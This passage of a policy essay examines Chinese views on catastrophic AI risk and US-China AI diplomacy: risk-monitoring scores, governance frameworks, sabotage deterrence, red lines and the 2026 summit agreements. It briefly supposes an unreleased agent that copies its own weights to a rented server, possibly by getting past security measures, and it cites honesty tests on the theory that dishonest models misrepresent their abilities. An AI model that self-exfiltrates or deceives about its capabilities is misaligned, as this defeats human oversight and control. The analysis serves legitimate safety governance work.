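Concordia runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from 15 developers worldwide in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores each model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, and tracks a risk index in each domain. In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control and 38% for biological risks.

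Risk trends differed among companies within each country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, risk in cyber offence, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell, which fits Tse's account of companies catching up on safeguards. But biological risk climbed steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, which is American. Concordia uses honesty tests as an early indicator of loss of control, on the theory that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities and intentions. Nearly a third of the models scored below 50 out of 100 on these tests.

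The 2026 results are less encouraging. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that by May safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for some of the increase. The findings cover the whole industry, including Chinese companies, and are hard to reconcile with any claim that developers anywhere put safety first.

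American companies don't set a high standard for comparison. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, no company earned better than a C- for existential safety, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Chinese companies were starting to do more. Concordia's newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that Moonshot's Kimi had curbs on cyber offence, and that ByteDance had a new safety department.

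### The warnings of autumn 2026

Official language about severe risks became much stronger in the second half of 2026. Xi prepared the way in July with his first speech at the World AI Conference. According to Xinhua's summary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), he wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe and controllable".

TC260 then published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. In the preface, TC260 observes that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, and an appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. This is good evidence for Tse's view, since the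 standards body is now discussing the same danger as researchers in Berkeley.

But TC260 also gives equal weight to development and safety, and calls innovation the "first priority". Its framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. That could matter a good deal in China, where companies have reason to please the regulator. The framework is still weaker than a "prerequisite", Tse's word, which implies that development waits until someone has dealt with the risk.

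Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in the CAC's journal the day before. He called for a comprehensive system of risk control, which China Daily made its headline (*Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). His priorities were those the China Media Project would expect. According to Syzov's *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), his greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and bots to spread rumours and stir up division. Chen also worried about AI that finds flaws in computer systems and writes malware to exploit them, which is a severe risk by any definition. He complained that countries with an advantage in AI might cite national security to restrict technology. An intelligence chief naturally thinks about enemies, but the essay gives Tse only limited support. It shows that the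 government takes AI's dangers seriously but puts the danger to the Party first.

The strongest statement came in mid-November from Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, which warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the warning about human survival is hard to attribute to translation. The Party's press had already discussed superintelligence in January, when the People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026).

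Some readers see the Qiushi article as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for red lines and for AI that always remains under human control, but also for enough room for industry to experiment. On 1 December, the People's Daily article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) called safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition for developing AI well. This wording is very close to the "prerequisite" in Tse's op-ed sixteen months earlier.

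Tse was right about how much attention China pays to AI safety, and the evidence for his view has since grown. Americans who say that China's leaders never think about catastrophic AI risk are out of date. But Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. TC260 and Qiushi have now warned about where such research could lead. The registration rules that Tse described wouldn't stop Zhipu from trying to build a self-training model, because they exempt internal research.

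## What Tse proposes instead of a race, and the replies

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, asked Congress to establish and fund an AGI Manhattan Project, a government-backed effort to reach AGI before China. This was the main recommendation of 32 in a report that also proposed restrictions on humanoid robots, according to AI News' *Manhattan Project 2.0?* (2024). Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would do the work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He thought everyone was heading towards AGI, so it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

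Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI. He argued that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, which is a reason to care about a race but not evidence that China is in one. Critics who went through the report found little evidence in it of such a race. They also found basic errors, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The lack of evidence matters more than the errors, because a panel can get a product's name wrong and still be right about China.

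Kuiken later offered an assumption about Chinese developers rather than evidence, at an event covered by The Washington Times (2025): "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He added that Americans should assume this at all times. No observation could count against this assumption, so it can't help anyone find out whether China is racing, though it may be a sensible precaution.

Neither Tse nor Concordia appears to have answered the commission in public, and the proposal didn't come up in his interview with Labenz. Some people in China, asked what might make their government take AGI seriously, have suggested that a prominent American state project would do so fastest. If they are right, the commission's proposal could create the Chinese rival that its report did not find. Tse's closest documented response is to a different American proposal, in which the two countries would threaten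 to sabotage each other's AI projects.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt and Wang had both warned Washington about losing to China, but in this paper they argued against an AGI Manhattan Project because China was unlikely to do nothing while the United States pursued one. They called their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

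If the United States began a project that could give it superintelligence, and with it power over every other country, China would fear that the Americans might lose control of the system or use it against China. China would therefore try to stop the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run through a cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing the data centre. Knowing this, the United States would not begin, and China would hold back for the same reason. The deterrent works only if each country can see what the other is building, can damage it, and can make credible threats.

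Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that he agreed with part of this. He considers dominance by a single superpower a "problematic objective" and was glad to see someone look for a stable alternative. But he doubted that anyone could say what should trigger an attack, because the arrival of superintelligence would be less visible than a nuclear test or a missile launch. He mentioned a graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which was then doubling every seven months, and asked whether some level on it would count as the start of an intelligence explosion. METR, which produces the graph, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, so governments would now have even less time to decide.

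He then considered the trigger from Beijing's side, asking whether Chinese sabotage would be justified if American talk of AGI by 2027 and the chip controls already look like a bid for monopoly. "I hope not," Tse said. Labenz agreed and added that a government that could not see clearly into a foreign data centre might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Tse also thinks that any country that endorses MAIM is declaring itself willing to go to war, because a large data centre is among a rival's most valuable assets. This seems somewhat overstated, since sabotage can start with malicious code and need not escalate to missiles. Still, a country that discovers an attack on its most important project can't know how far the attacker means to go. His complaint about the trigger is stronger, but it also raises a problem for his own plan, which starts with red lines and so requires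 someone to be able to tell when they are crossed.

### Red lines, tests and emergency plans

Tse proposes that the leading AI powers first agree on limits to what their most advanced models can do. These would rule out, for example, models that help spread weapons of mass destruction, copy themselves without human help, or improve themselves until people can no longer understand or control them. Developers would test continuously for early signs of these abilities, and countries and companies would share the most relevant results under a common protocol. They would also agree in advance how to respond to a warning, such as by adding security measures or requiring human oversight. Concordia's framework with the Shanghai AI Lab already sets red lines and early warnings of this kind for a single developer, but the new difficulty is making them work between two governments that distrust each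 other.

Concordia has tried out the emergency part on a small scale by running an international dialogue about crises such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Tse said the policymakers present were surprised to hear that this could happen within a few years. For the longer term, he points to aviation, where aircraft flying between Singapore and China, or Europe and the United States, follow the same safety standards. This comparison makes his plan look easier than it is, because airlines gain little from secretly flying dangerous planes and everyone notices a crash, whereas an AI company might gain a great deal from a model that had crossed a red line.

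Whether a model that copies itself crosses the plan's red line depends on the details. For example, a company in Hangzhou might be testing an unreleased agent that moves its trained parameters to a rented server and starts a second copy there. If the testers gave the agent access to the files and told it to copy them, it was doing ordinary system administration. If it got past security measures or acted without being asked, the result is far more alarming. The two governments would have to define the red line in that much detail. Otherwise, each could call the same behaviour harmless in its own models and a violation in the other's.

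Suppose they had done so, and Beijing reported the result to Washington. American officials would want to repeat the test. They could download an open-weight model, but this one is unreleased, and the system is meant to catch problems before release. They would need access through the company or a neutral tester. Tse recommends Singapore as a meeting place because it has its own AI safety institute and hosts offices of both American and Chinese companies. But whoever tested the model might also learn about its other abilities and its weaknesses, which Beijing would be reluctant to reveal.

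*MAD problem*, an article on possible cooperation between America and China, describes a less demanding arrangement. The two countries could adopt the same measures of dangerous behaviour without sharing their results. This would protect secrets and might lead both countries to take similar precautions independently. But America would have to trust that China had tested its strongest model and acted on the results.

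Under the emergency plan, the company would then have to isolate the agent, look for escaped copies and perhaps stop training a more capable successor. Both countries would want to help with the search, since a copy could be running on an American server. Stopping the training would be harder, because the company would fall behind its competitors and the Americans couldn't easily check that it had stopped. They might need inspectors, or records of the company's chip and electricity use. Tse's plan therefore looks more workable for sharing warnings than for enforcing limits. Its great advantage over MAIM is that a mistaken warning leads to talks rather than an attack.

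### Trust, and the value of a lead

Labenz told Tse that many current and former American officials would grant that China regulates medical chatbots sensibly and protects its children from AI girlfriends, but would still say that nobody can trust the Chinese Communist Party on military power or superintelligence, so the United States has to assume the worst. Tse acknowledged distrust on both sides, then gave his reasons for doubting that China has a secret project. Even if those reasons are good, they concern what China is doing now and wouldn't let an American inspector confirm that China was keeping a promise to stop.

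The case for racing doesn't depend on China sprinting today. Even if there were only a 5% chance that China would gain lasting dominance if the United States slowed down, someone who thinks such dominance would end freedom for billions of people could reasonably make large sacrifices to avoid it. An agreement might make matters worse, because a country that complied would lose if the other cheated. Trump expressed the underlying belief in July 2026: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), which reports the remark, calls such talk concerning given the extreme risks.

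On this view, an American lead also helps diplomacy. China would have a reason to negotiate if it were behind, because it could gain from limits on the United States, but it would have little reason to accept limits if it were ahead. A comfortable lead would also give American companies time to spend on safety. Some of this can persuade people who aren't hawks. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, wants to keep the American lead while talking to Beijing, though Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, also warns against either country racing ahead without engaging the other on the dangers.

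The argument from a small chance of disaster also applies to the risks of racing. If going faster cut the chance of Chinese dominance by three percentage points but raised the chance of losing control of AI by four, and the two outcomes were equally bad, going faster would be a mistake. Nobody knows the real numbers, but anyone who justifies speed by the risk of Chinese dominance has to estimate how much speed adds to the risk of losing control, which the race claim usually omits.

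This disagreement has practical implications for chip export controls. People who want a lead see the controls as the best way to keep it, while Tse considers them perhaps one of the most significant obstacles to cooperation, at least from the Chinese side. He says the Chinese AI industry views them as a clear attempt to hold back the country's technology and keep the United States ahead. He thinks they could also deny ordinary Chinese people a better life, because much of the computing power goes to civilian uses such as medical diagnosis.

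American accounts of the policy support part of that interpretation. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that the Biden administration designed every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The rules also affected other countries. The first package drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, according to The Cairo Review, and a later rule limited access to American technology worldwide, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted in The Wire China. A supporter of the controls could accept all this and still say they are worth the resentment they cause in China.

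In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up quickly, but he has since partly changed his view on speed. In September 2026 he called for pacing the frontier so that safety work could keep up with the most capable models. This is good evidence that someone can take the Chinese threat seriously and still come to worry that progress is too fast, but it isn't evidence that he now shares Tse's view of China. A person who distrusts Beijing might want the controls all the more, because they would let American companies slow down without losing their lead.

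Tse would rather the two countries worked together to create the time needed to control AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, took a similar position before Trump and Xi met in September 2026. It argued that controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could start creating it at their meeting.

### What the two governments have agreed

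Tse has been optimistic about cooperation since at least May 2024, when he and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng discussed shared norms for AI on Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The two governments held their first talks on AI risk the same month. That November, as the commission was calling for an AGI Manhattan Project, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan calls this the two governments' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. Tse told Labenz that the statement would have seemed surprising a few years earlier, but that it was very general and officials still had to work out how to put it into practice. He hoped they would extend the principle to other critical decisions.

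The talks then lapsed until 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Carnegie Endowment urged them to start a conversation about AI at the Beijing summit, arguing that conditions were much better than in 2024. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

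The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term AI and prefers "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the name doesn't mean that the two sides had agreed to discuss systems far more capable than people. China called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence in its announcement, carried by Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

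On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he also warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

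Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said that they had also discussed superintelligence, without explaining what it meant. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Tse had hoped for this extension of the nuclear principle.

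The results only partly match his plan. The incident channel is a start on emergency procedures, but it is of little use until officials know what to report and how the other side will respond. Bessent spoke of exchanging testing methods, whereas Tse wants countries to exchange test results as well. The agreements on nuclear weapons and military decisions restrict how governments use AI, but they wouldn't stop a company from building a model that can copy or improve itself.

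The talks support Tse's claim that the two countries can cooperate while they compete, which many Americans doubted when he wrote his op-ed. They also count against the idea that China is the country refusing all limits. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has expressed willingness to work on global AI governance since at least 2017, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a research institute, has a reason to welcome such statements because it wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Xi also gives up little by making such statements, because limits on the most advanced models would bind American companies first.

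Both sides can cite the export controls as evidence. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi agreed to the guardrails anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the controls prevent cooperation, and it fits the case for bargaining from a lead. But the controls may be one reason the agreements contain so little. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips remained a major dispute after the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could strain the truce.

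The Carnegie Endowment expects each country to make the most important decisions at home, out of national and political self-interest, rather than through negotiation. It still sees value in talks, because a government that knows what precautions its rival is taking has less reason to assume the worst. Tse wants more than that from diplomacy, but neither government has announced a limit on how capable its own companies' models may become.
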